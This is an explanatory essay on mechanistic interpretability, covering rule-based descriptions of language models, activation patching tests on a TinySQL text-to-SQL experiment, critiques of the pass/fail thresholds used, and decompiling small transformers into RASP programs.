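# Why the behaviour of language models is hard to describe by rules once a task has no clear algorithm

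## What it means to describe a model by rules

A language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. It learns to do this from examples, without a programmer writing down the steps. A rule-based description is an attempt to state what the network does in rules of the form "if the input has this property, the output will have that one", which someone can check against the model's outputs or the computation inside it.

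Some tasks, such as "return the most frequent letter", are easy to describe by rules. A program can count how often each letter occurs, output the one with the highest count, and settle ties by a convention such as alphabetical order. For the string "babcba" it returns b, and the same rules work for a string of any length. Nobody can write a similar procedure for "reply helpfully to this complaint". If a customer reports that a parcel arrived late and broken, one good reply apologises and offers a refund, another asks for a photograph and the order number, and the two may not share a sentence. Guidelines such as "be polite" help a person who already knows how to write letters, but they do not determine what the next word should be. Such tasks are called open-ended, because many outputs are acceptable and good answers need not follow any single procedure.

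In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) tried to define tasks like letter counting. In such a task, the inputs and outputs are discrete symbols, a finite number of rules relates the symbols to each other, and an algorithm that uses the rules determines the output unambiguously. They say text generation might also fit this definition, but it may have many rules that are hard to list completely, and they chose easier cases instead.

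### Three meanings of "rule"

The word "rule" covers three different things in this field, and a claim that holds for one of them can fail for the others.

A rule for the correct answer defines what the output should be, such as "the letter with the highest count". The rule is part of the task, so it holds whether or not anyone has trained a model on that task.

A rule for the outputs predicts what a particular model will return, including its mistakes. Suppose the task is to name the most frequent letter in a string, and a model counts correctly up to fifty letters but returns the last letter of any longer string. "The most frequent letter" is still the correct answer to the task, but a good rule for this model's outputs must include the switch to the last letter after fifty.

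A rule for the computation specifies which quantities the model computes to produce its output, from which parts of the input, and in what order.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, shows that a rule can match a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 7 gives 4, and the rule for the correct answer is to add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by twelve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that learned a task of this kind using a Fourier method, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Roughly, the model represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines, and combines these to get the angle of the sum. Its answers fit the rule "add, then take the remainder", but it doesn't compute them that way. A machine that had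 stored the answers for all 144 pairs of hours would also give the same outputs, without doing any arithmetic.

Outputs alone are not enough to determine which computation produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic study on this basis. Behavioural study examines only pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set, which is enough to propose and test rules for the outputs. Mechanistic study examines the values and parameters inside the network, which provide the kind of evidence needed for a rule about the computation. It requires access to the model's internals, which people outside the company that runs the model often lack.

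This distinction resembles an older one between three levels of analysis, which the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's levels to argue for studying which algorithms language models learn. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Rules for the correct answer belong to the computational level, and rules for the computation belong to the algorithmic level. Rules for the outputs do not fit neatly into any level, because they describe what a system does even where it fails to solve its problem.

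### The parts of a model, and how to test claims about them

Rules for a model's computation refer to parts of the network, so stating them requires some technical terms. The models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the transformer outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often use the difference between two logits, such as those of a right and a wrong answer, to measure how much more probable the model makes one than the other.

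Between the input and the logits, each position has a vector, a long list of numbers, to which every layer adds something. This running sum is the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a layer as two additions:

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

Here $H_{k-1}$ holds the vectors of all positions before layer $k$. The attention step, Attn, consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, and brings in information from them according to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position independently. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so 144 heads and twelve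 MLP layers. Because the output of every component reaches all later components, *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections in this model, which is very small by present standards.

A neuron, meaning a single unit in an MLP layer, often does not stand for one concept. It may respond strongly to several that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the values inside the network during a run) that responds to some property of the text, such as being about disease. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a feature as a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses, unlike heads and neurons, which are places in the architecture.

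Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which people or another language model label based on the texts that activate it. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

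The labels can also be fragile. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, choosing the most disruptive swap, and compared the twenty most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 for the sparse autoencoders of five small models. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of these paraphrases. A rule of the form "if this feature is active, then ..." may therefore stop applying when someone rewords the sentence.

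A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, formally defines it as a subset of the edges in a graph whose nodes are the model's components and whose edges are the connections between them. Saying that a circuit produces a behaviour is a causal claim, and the standard test is activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the model's choice of city depends on that activation. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter instead leaves the circuit alone, overwrites everything outside it with activations from an altered input, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

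Faithfulness is how closely a description or circuit reproduces what the full model does, but there is no single scale for it. *MechRL* scores it by how much the output probabilities change. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, count the share of inputs on which the simplified version makes the same top prediction as the original at every position scored in training, and they accept 90%. Ladner and Althoff require a guaranteed limit on the error for all inputs in a neighbourhood, which is far more demanding. A claim that a description is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the inputs.

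Even a faithful circuit is not yet a rule, because someone still has to describe what it computes. Huang and colleagues point out that circuits usually hold for inputs of one length and one template, and do not directly yield a procedure that works at any length.

### Primitives and white-box algorithms

To describe what a circuit computes, we name the operations it performs. An algorithmic primitive is a basic, clearly defined operation used to build procedures, such as copying, comparing, looking up or counting. For example, the procedure "return the most frequent letter" needs two primitives, counting and comparing.

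Researchers can derive a list of primitives from a known algorithm or from observations of a model, and the two lists may differ. Eberle and colleagues break a known algorithm down into its basic elements. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, start from the model and define a primitive as any minimal computational operation they observe while it reasons. In their example, the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and one primitive is to retrieve the nearest neighbour of the current city. Unlike the first method, the second does not require a known algorithm, but the observer has to decide what counts as one operation.

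A list of operations also has to be short enough to be useful. A language model's parameters, together with the instructions for multiplying them, already describe it exactly by rules, but only in a trivial sense. Fujisawa and Kanai exclude such descriptions with their notion of a white-box algorithm, which is short enough that people can express it in natural language or a programming language and carry it out in practice. The letter-counting procedure easily meets this criterion, but a network with billions of parameters does not, even though it is also an algorithm. Fujisawa and Kanai concede that the criterion is relative and qualitative, and they give no maximum number of lines or steps. In practice, a description can be judged by whether a person with only the written rules could work out the model's answer to a new input.

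### Why an evaluator wants such rules

Counting a model's right answers shows how often it is right on the inputs tested, but not whether it will be right on others. The model may have learned something that carries over to new inputs, or it may depend on a shortcut, a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the available data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites a well-known case from the SNLI benchmark, where a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence reached 67% accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing.

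Testing on held-out data does not help, because that data usually comes from the same source and contains the same pattern. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found this in fake news and sarcasm detection, where the length of a text was enough of a clue to inflate the scores. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that a model that learned to write database queries without being shown the database's layout still got 93.5% of table and column names right.

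Better behavioural tests can catch some of this. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately planted shortcut. During training, a signal in the written-out solution steps agreed with the right answer. In one version, the signal was whether the final answer fell on an even or an odd position. The test kept the format but removed the link between the signal and the answer. Models trained on the full written-out steps usually kept following the signal, while a design that hid it from the model stayed accurate. The test worked because the experimenters knew which signal to separate from the answer. An evaluator of a model trained on a large part of the internet has no list of such signals, and would like to look at the computation directly.

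Habibi and colleagues propose using rules to evaluate a model's mechanism. For a given task, the evaluator writes rules in symbolic logic that any circuit must satisfy to solve the task reliably. These rules specify what information the circuit has to use and which changes to the input should leave the answer unchanged. The evaluator then uses interventions such as activation patching to test whether the model satisfies the rules on each example. The result is a pass rate for the mechanism, to report alongside the model's accuracy.

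Describing a model by rules requires an evaluator who can say what the right mechanism would look like. *Beyond Accuracy*, a position paper, lists among the limits of its method that "symbolic rules become hard to define for complex tasks lacking clear algorithmic primitives". Its one experiment uses a task with a clear procedure, so the paper acknowledges this difficulty but does not test it. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) raises a similar problem with natural-language benchmarks, many of which have no verifiable algorithm, such as a parse tree or a circuit diagram, to compare with the model's internals.

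Elsewhere in the paper, Habibi and colleagues go beyond saying that rules are hard to define. They restrict their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, such as retrieval or parsing. They exclude open-ended and creative generation because several quite different algorithms may be equally valid there, and no single mechanistic criterion is appropriate. If rules were merely hard to define, more work or better tools might produce them. But if several different computations can produce a helpful reply to the complaint, a rule that required one of them would reject models that answer well.

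## Writing rules for a task with a known procedure, and testing them

The experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* uses a task for which rules ought to be easy to write. Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and then tested both copies against rules about where their answers should come from. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the wider case for such tests, arguing that an account of why a model behaves as it does can serve as an evaluation of the model if we can trust the account. The right procedure for the SQL task is known, so it is a good place to check whether the rules can be trusted.

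### The task and its intended procedure

A database keeps its data in tables with named columns, and the schema lists those names. The request "show me the salary from employees" becomes the query `SELECT salary FROM employees`, and the names in the query have to match the schema exactly. If a user asks for "earnings" and the column is called `salary`, a query for `earnings` produces an error.

The intended procedure is to find the table in the schema that the request refers to, find the column that fits each requested item, and copy those names into a fixed frame of SQL keywords. Most of this is looking up and copying. Matching items to columns is harder to specify, because nobody has a short program that recognises every English phrase for a salary. An evaluator can avoid this problem by requiring the model to consult the schema and leaving open how it recognises synonyms, so even for this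 task the rules cover only part of the computation.

The data and the training recipe come from *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a synthetic dataset for research on model internals. In the dataset's simpler levels, each example has a request, a schema with one table, and the correct query. The generator takes the table's name from a list of 200 and its two to twelve column names from a pool of 300. Fifty templates supply the wording of the requests. In the harder "synonym" versions, the generator replaces 80% of the table names and 50% of the column names in the request with other words. One such request asks for "recent message", "date of birth" and "reply id" from "refinement options", and the correct query selects last_message, birthday and response_id from search_filters.

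Harrasse and colleagues added the synonyms because requests in the plain version contain the exact table and column names, so a model can copy them instead of finding them in the schema. When they swapped names in either the request or the schema, they found that their smallest model took table names from the schema but column names from the request. Accuracy on the plain version could not show which source the model used, because the names in both are the same.

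### Turning the procedure into conditions

Habibi and colleagues start from what any correct mechanism must do. If a model gets a column name from the schema, changing that name in the schema should affect its answer, and restoring the original information inside the network should undo the effect. To test this, the evaluator needs pairs of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that differs in a single relevant detail.

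The test is activation patching, with the three runs that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on the altered one, and a patched run on the altered prompt with one activation restored from the clean run. In each run the evaluator records a logit difference,

$$s = \mathrm{logit}(\text{original name}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{rival name}),$$

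which is positive when the model favours the original name. Two quantities summarise the three runs. The sensitivity gap is how far the corruption moves the logit difference, and the recovered fraction is how much of that movement the patch reverses:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

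A recovered fraction of 1 means that the patched run matches the clean one, and 0 means that the patch had no effect. With the thresholds that Habibi and colleagues chose, the conditions are

$$\text{R1: } |\Delta| \ge 0.4 \text{ logits}, \qquad \text{R2: } \rho \ge 0.9.$$

A pass rate also requires one verdict per pair. The natural rule, R3, is that a pair passes if R1 and R2 both hold. Requiring R1 also excludes pairs where Δ is close to zero, for which R2 is unreliable because the recovered fraction is calculated by dividing by Δ.

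Suppose a user asks for "earnings from employees". The clean schema has a column named salary, and the corrupted schema has wages in its place. The difference between the logits for salary and wages is 2.1 in the clean run and 0.6 in the corrupted run, so Δ is 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. The evaluator then patches in the clean activation at the position of the changed word, in an early layer, and the difference rises to 2.0. The recovered fraction is (2.0 − 0.6) / 1.5, or 93%, so the pair passes.

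### What the two models did

Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. They included the schema with each training request for only one copy, which represents the intended procedure. The other copy had to learn which names usually go with which phrases, so it represents memorisation. The rule test used 100 prompt pairs and five types of corruption.

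| Measure | Trained without schemas | Trained with schemas | Gap (points) | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy | 93.5% | 99.1% | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Exact match of the whole query | 72.1% | 94.0% | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Rule pass rate | 59% | 76% | 17 | 1.7 |

Habibi and colleagues compare the rules with field accuracy, which makes the copy without schemas look far more competent than the rules do. The rules look less useful when compared with exact match, an ordinary behavioural measure that needs no access to the network. Exact match separates the two models by 22 points, while the rules separate them by 17. The rules look even less useful in the last column, which divides one model's failure rate by the other's. The copy without schemas makes seven times as many errors in names as the other copy, but fails the rules less than twice as often.

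The high field accuracy is also less surprising than it looks, because the model could reach it by copying some names and memorizing synonyms for the rest. In the simplest level of TinySQL, an average query names about four columns and one table. In the synonym version, the request contains roughly two of the four column names word for word, and it contains the exact table name one time in five. Copying from the request would therefore get about 44% of the names right. The model could memorize which synonyms match the other names, since the training split has 76,500 examples and an average table name appears in about 380 of them. The test examples are new combinations of names from the same lists.

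Small error rates per name also add up over a query. If errors were independent, the copy with 93.5% accuracy per name would get all five names right 71% of the time, close to the 72.1% that Habibi and colleagues measured. The same calculation for the other copy gives 96%, against a measured 94.0%. Exact match therefore gives much the same information as field accuracy, but makes the gap between the copies easier to see.

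A simpler test would probably separate the models further. The evaluator could write schemas with names from outside the two lists and count correct queries. A model that has only a dictionary of old names can't produce a new one unless the request happens to contain it, whereas a model that reads the schema can at least copy it. This test requires no patching, but someone has to suspect that a model is using a dictionary, and researchers test mechanisms in the hope of catching shortcuts that nobody thought of.

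The rule pass rates are somewhat uncertain. If we treat them as independent proportions of 100 pairs each, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about 4 to 30 points. But the pass rates are safer to argue from than the effect sizes, which differ between the text of *Beyond Accuracy* and its results table.

### Why a model trained without schemas passes

The 59% matters more than the gap, because a model that learned the task without ever seeing a schema should almost never pass a test of whether it uses one. If 59% of pairs pass for reasons unrelated to the intended procedure, and the same rate applies to the other copy, then only 17 of the remaining 41 points, about two fifths, are evidence that the copy trained with schemas uses them. The assumption is crude, but a raw score of 76% clearly needs to be compared with a baseline.

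If a prompt contained no schema, corrupting the schema would change nothing, so Δ would be exactly zero and the pair would fail R1. So when the copy trained without schemas falsely passed, either its test prompt included a schema or the corruption altered some other part of the prompt.

If the prompt included a schema, the model faced a kind of text that its SQL training had never contained. That training had not taught it to take names from a schema, but the extra words could still shift its logits. A shift of 0.4 is enough to pass R1, but it changes the odds between two names by a factor of only about 1.5. In the salary example, if the logit difference falls from 2.1 to 1.7, the probability that the model chooses salary over wages falls from 89% to 85%, counting only those two names. The model would go on writing salary, even though that column no longer exists.

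If the corruption instead altered the request, even a model that relies on a memorised dictionary would have to respond to the change, because no model can do the task without using the request. Sensitivity to that change is therefore not evidence that the model uses the schema. In TinySQL, Harrasse and colleagues replace table or column names in the request as well as in the schema, because they want to trace all the information the model uses. Anyone who adapts such a scheme to test for schema use should report the pass rate for each type of corruption separately, since the pooled rate mixes tests of different claims.

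Another weakness of R1 is that it uses the absolute value of the change, so it can hold even when the logit difference moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the difference is 1.0 with salary in the schema and 1.6 after wages replaces it. Removing salary from the schema has made the model more confident in salary, the opposite of what the intended procedure would do. Yet |Δ| is 0.6, so R1 holds. If the patch brings the difference back to 1.02, the recovered fraction is (1.02 − 1.6) / (1.0 − 1.6), or 97%. The two minus signs cancel, so R2 holds too.

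Requiring Δ to be positive would remove these cases, but the requirement would still be weak. In the worked example, Δ was 1.5, well above the threshold, yet the corrupted run still had a logit difference of 0.6 in favour of salary, even though the schema now contained only wages. A model that followed the schema would have switched to wages. To test whether the schema determines the answer, an evaluator should therefore require the logit difference to change sign, and the worked example would fail that test. This stricter test needs a replacement that gives the question a new right answer. Replacing salary with wages does this, but replacing it with a random word leaves no column for the intended procedure to choose.

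### Restoring an early activation

R1 uses only the model's outputs, so an evaluator with access to the logits can calculate Δ without looking inside the network. The claim to be testing a mechanism therefore depends on R2, which may be very easy to pass.

Suppose the two prompts differ in one token. Before the first layer, the vectors at all other positions are identical in the two runs, because each depends only on its own token and position. Replacing the vector at the changed position with its clean value therefore makes the rest of the computation identical to the clean run, so $s_{\text{patched}} = s_{\text{clean}}$ and the recovered fraction is 100%. This holds for any network with a non-zero Δ, even one with random weights. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* discusses the same situation for a different task and calls the result before layer 0 obvious, since the changed token is the only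 difference.

The result is no longer guaranteed one layer later, because attention heads have by then copied some information from the changed token to later positions, where a patch at the original position cannot retrieve it. Recovery can still be high if most of the information remains at the original position. Whether R2 tests anything at an early layer therefore depends on which layer the evaluator patches and on whether "layer 0" means that layer's input or its output. Nanda patches the start of each layer. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* describes how the widely used TransformerLens library gives access to both points.

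The layer numbering in this experiment is hard to settle. Habibi and colleagues refer to layers 0 to 2 of TinyStories-33M. Harrasse and colleagues say the model of that name in their study has two layers, which would be layers 0 and 1. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts two versions, *TinyStories 33M* and *TinyStories-2Layers-33M*. In a two-layer network, "layer 2" could only mean the point after the last layer, and the range from 0 to 2 would cover the entire network. The argument that R2 is easy to pass is an inference from the method. It would be weaker if the patches came after a layer that had already moved the schema information elsewhere, or if the changed name had several tokens and the patch restored only one.

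TinySQL gives another reason to look beyond the early layers. Harrasse and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors of an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In a 24-layer model, SQL keywords became more likely in early layers, and table names only in deeper ones. If the model matches names to the schema in those deeper layers, a patch at the start restores the information needed for the lookup but cannot show that the model then performs the lookup correctly.

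Patching a later layer can restore the correct answer even when the important computation happened earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that this is because an activation copied from the clean run has already received clean input from every earlier layer. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output repairs the answer, although the head is just as necessary.

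Denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the behaviour needs the activations they replace. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade answers, also lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. Habibi and colleagues measure restoration, so R2 is a test of sufficiency. Noising at the same early position would add little, because corrupting the only changed token before layer 0 recreates the corrupted prompt.

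To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a more demanding test, which overwrites everything outside the circuit on a wide range of prompts. In the SQL task, a researcher would name the heads that carry a column name from the schema to the answer and corrupt the rest. Path patching tests the connections between components by changing the signal that one component sends to another while leaving its other effects unchanged. Both tests require a much more specific hypothesis than "the answer depends on the schema".

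An easier improvement is to add a control that uses the same prompt but renames a column the user did not ask for, such as hire_date. This should barely affect a model that looks up the right column, but a model that reacts to any unfamiliar word in the schema may shift as much as before. The control would separate these two cases, which R1 does not distinguish.

### Choosing the thresholds

A threshold turns a continuous measurement into a pass or a fail. A pair with Δ = 0.39 fails and one with 0.41 passes, although the model treats them almost identically. A pair with Δ = 5 counts no more than the one at 0.41. Two models could have the same pass rate even if one depended on the schema ten times as strongly as the other.

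Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such cut-offs for exploring a network, where several components often contribute a little and none reaches the cut-off alone. They object less to cut-offs for confirming a finished hypothesis, which is how the SQL rules use them. They also give 90% as an example of a reasonable target for a circuit, since requiring exactly 100% would bring in every minor component. This gives R2's threshold some precedent, but their target was for a small set of components that together reproduce a behaviour. Reaching it is much easier with a patch that nearly restores the whole input.

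The thresholds also interact. At Δ = 0.4, a recovered fraction of at least 90% means that the patched logit difference falls short of the clean one by at most 0.04. At Δ = 4, it can fall short by up to 0.4. R2 also sets only a lower limit, so a patch that overshoots the clean run passes. If the patched difference in the worked example were 2.7, the recovered fraction would be 140%. Since R2 is meant to show that the patch restores the original computation, an upper limit would make sense too.

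Habibi and colleagues check their thresholds. This kind of check can show whether the comparison between the two models depends on one convenient cut-off, but not whether a pass means what the evaluator intends, because a pair may pass under a wide range of cut-offs even when the model moves the wrong way or the patch restores the entire input.

It would be better to base the 0.4 threshold on the size of the shifts that occur when the schema is irrelevant. The evaluator could rename unrequested columns in several hundred prompts, record |Δ| each time, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the recorded values exceed it. The copy trained without schemas could serve the same purpose. Habibi and colleagues use it as a subject that the test should catch, but its pass rate also estimates how often the test gives a false positive.

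Harrasse and colleagues show why a baseline is useful. They looked for the circuits behind SQL generation with two methods and compared the overlap between the results with the overlap produced by random circuits. For one model, 87.5% of the first-layer components matched, against 53% for random circuits, which is fairly convincing. For another, the overlap was 70%, which would have looked like agreement if random circuits had not reached 75%.

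### How much depends on the prompts

An evaluator has to know that the corruption was fair before concluding that a model has failed a rule. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that patching can push activations outside the range that occurs in normal use. When that happens, the model's response shows how it handles an unusual internal state, which may have little to do with how it handles ordinary text.

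Zhang and Nanda measured this problem in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be Mary. Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary sentences they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the vector for the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" instead gives another ordinary sentence, whose answer is John, and the heads worked as usual with the roles of the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in a comparable word. For SQL, that favours swapping in a plausible column name rather than noise or a random word.

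The result also depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three. The two experiments traced different information through the same model. Five types of corruption in a rule test likewise measure five different things about a model, and it may do well on some and badly on others.

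Even prompts of the same type can give different results. Harrasse and colleagues patched four prompts that each contained a three-column table and a request for only the first column, and the patterns differed between prompts. They found such variation throughout their examples. A pass rate averages over this variation, so two evaluators with different samples of 100 prompts could get noticeably different rates for the same model.

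The logit difference can also mislead on single pairs, because it rises both when the logit for the right answer rises and when the logit for the wrong answer falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They suggest checking the logit for each answer separately. In the salary example, the evaluator would look for a rise in the logit for "salary" after the patch. If it stayed the same while the logit for "wages" fell sharply, the evaluator would suspect that the patch had only damaged the model.

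### When a good model breaks the rules

The copy trained with schemas failed on 24% of the pairs, yet it wrote 94% of its queries correctly. Some of these failures may reflect weaknesses in the model, and others may come from the rules, because the task has more than one sound procedure.

When the request contains the exact column name, the model can produce the right query by copying that name, without using the schema. Changing the schema may then have little effect on the model's output, which R1 would count as a failure. About half the column names in TinySQL's synonym data can be copied this way, so training on that data can encourage a model to use the schema only when copying won't work. Whether copying counts as a shortcut depends on the requests the evaluator expects in use. It is harmless if every request will contain exact names, but the model needs to check the schema if users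 will mistype names or refer to columns that no longer exist.

A model can also have both routes. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, which is on if either of its two inputs is on. Suppose a model has learned that "earnings" usually means salary and can also read the schema. After the schema changes, the memorised association still supports salary, so Δ may be too small to pass R1. The same model might handle a completely new column well, because its dictionary has no entry that conflicts with the schema. R1 would then reject a mechanism that generalises as the evaluator hoped.

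A related problem is that noising experiments can make a component that is important in normal use look fairly unimportant. In some networks, backup heads take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

The difficulty also grows with the size of the model. In Harrasse and colleagues' two-layer network, keeping selected attention heads and switching off the others preserved 85% of the accuracy on simple queries. In their larger models, the same approach selected few heads and preserved only 5 to 10%. The researchers had to keep whole layers instead, and for the model with half a billion parameters, keeping 14 of its 24 layers gave 72%. The SQL procedure was the same, but they could no longer point to a small part of the network that carried it out. An evaluator can still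 run R1 on such a model, since R1 needs only the outputs, but the tests that would connect the rules to the model's internal mechanism become much harder to set up.

All of these rules start from a person's idea of the right procedure, so testing them can only confirm or reject mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. The alternative is to infer the rules from the trained network. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) propose doing this with inductive logic.

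## Extracting a program from a small trained model

Huang and colleagues train small transformers on tasks such as copying and sorting, then rewrite each network as a program that computes the same function. They delete and simplify lines for as long as the program still matches the network. On some tasks, only a few readable lines remain. Rule-based description works best here, because nobody has to propose the model's procedure in advance and the program's rules are not tied to one prompt template.

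### A programming language with a transformer's operations

The programs are written in a variant of RASP, a language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to mirror the operations of a transformer. A transformer has no loops and applies a fixed number of layers, each working on all positions of the text at once, so a RASP program is a short series of operations on whole sequences. Bau Lab's *Thinking Like Transformers* explains that every program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. An element-wise operation, like an MLP layer, changes each position's value without using the other positions. The select and aggregate operations together correspond to an attention head. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, select takes two sequences and a true-or-false condition, and aggregate averages the values at the positions that meet the condition.

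Reversing the word "cat" takes one operation of each kind. The letters have positions 0, 1 and 2. An element-wise operation subtracts each position from 2, which gives 2, 1 and 0. Select then pairs each original position with the computed one, so position 0 goes with position 2. Aggregate fetches the letter at each paired position, which gives "tac".

Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP", which is closer to a real transformer. Its select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. If $\alpha(i,s)$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $s$, then aggregate computes a weighted average of the values $w$ at position $i$ and all earlier positions:

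$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}.$$

A further operation, project, turns a variable into logits for the next token. The starting variables are lists with a single 1, which marks the token or the position. In most of the variables computed from these, each entry still has a meaning, such as "the share of letters so far that are b". The entries of a residual stream vector usually have no such meaning on their own, which is the main reason a D-RASP program is easier to read than the network.

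### Rewriting the network

The translation turns a transformer with one layer and one head into a program of 13 lines. It separates sums that the network keeps together. At the input, the vector at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. The attention head scores two positions by multiplying their vectors, so the score expands like $(t+p)(t'+p')$ into four products, and the program has a select line for each. Two aggregate lines collect the tokens and the positions separately, and one element-wise line represents the MLP. Five project lines convert the resulting variables into logits, and the last line adds these up and applies the softmax.

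Huang and colleagues prove that such a program computes the same function as the network, provided that one component behaves simply. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors as they enter attention and MLP layers, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the effect of the token part depends on everything else in the sum, and the terms no longer separate. The proof therefore assumes that a constant $\gamma'$ can replace the division:

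$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

The translation is exact only for a network that satisfies this assumption. For a trained network, Huang and colleagues fit the constants and check whether the outputs stay nearly the same. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to satisfy the assumption with little loss in performance.

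The translated program can be very long. Each head makes a new copy of every existing variable, and Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into parts that take one variable each, which doubles the total. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Every head also needs a select line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network of this kind becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616. Nearly all of these are select lines in the last layer, where each of the four heads needs 2,000 × 2,000 of them. By the same formula, GPT-2 small would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

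### Cutting the program down

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection between components. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, so that it carries no information about the input. This is a relative of activation patching, with a learned constant in place of an activation from another prompt. Training adjusts the gates and the constants to minimise

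$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates}).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the procedure will give up to remove a connection. The researchers first prune connections between whole components, then split the surviving connections into paths and prune those, and finally prune individual select operations, without ever writing out the 16 million lines. They repeat this with many values of $\lambda$ and keep the shortest program that passes their faithfulness test.

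The remaining lines still contain matrices of learned numbers. The researchers try to replace each matrix with a primitive from a library they wrote by hand. One primitive, `k==q`, gives a high score when two values are equal, and another, `k==q-1`, picks out the position just before the current one. For MLPs, the library includes an operation that sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. When no primitive works for a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers and inspect it as a heat map.

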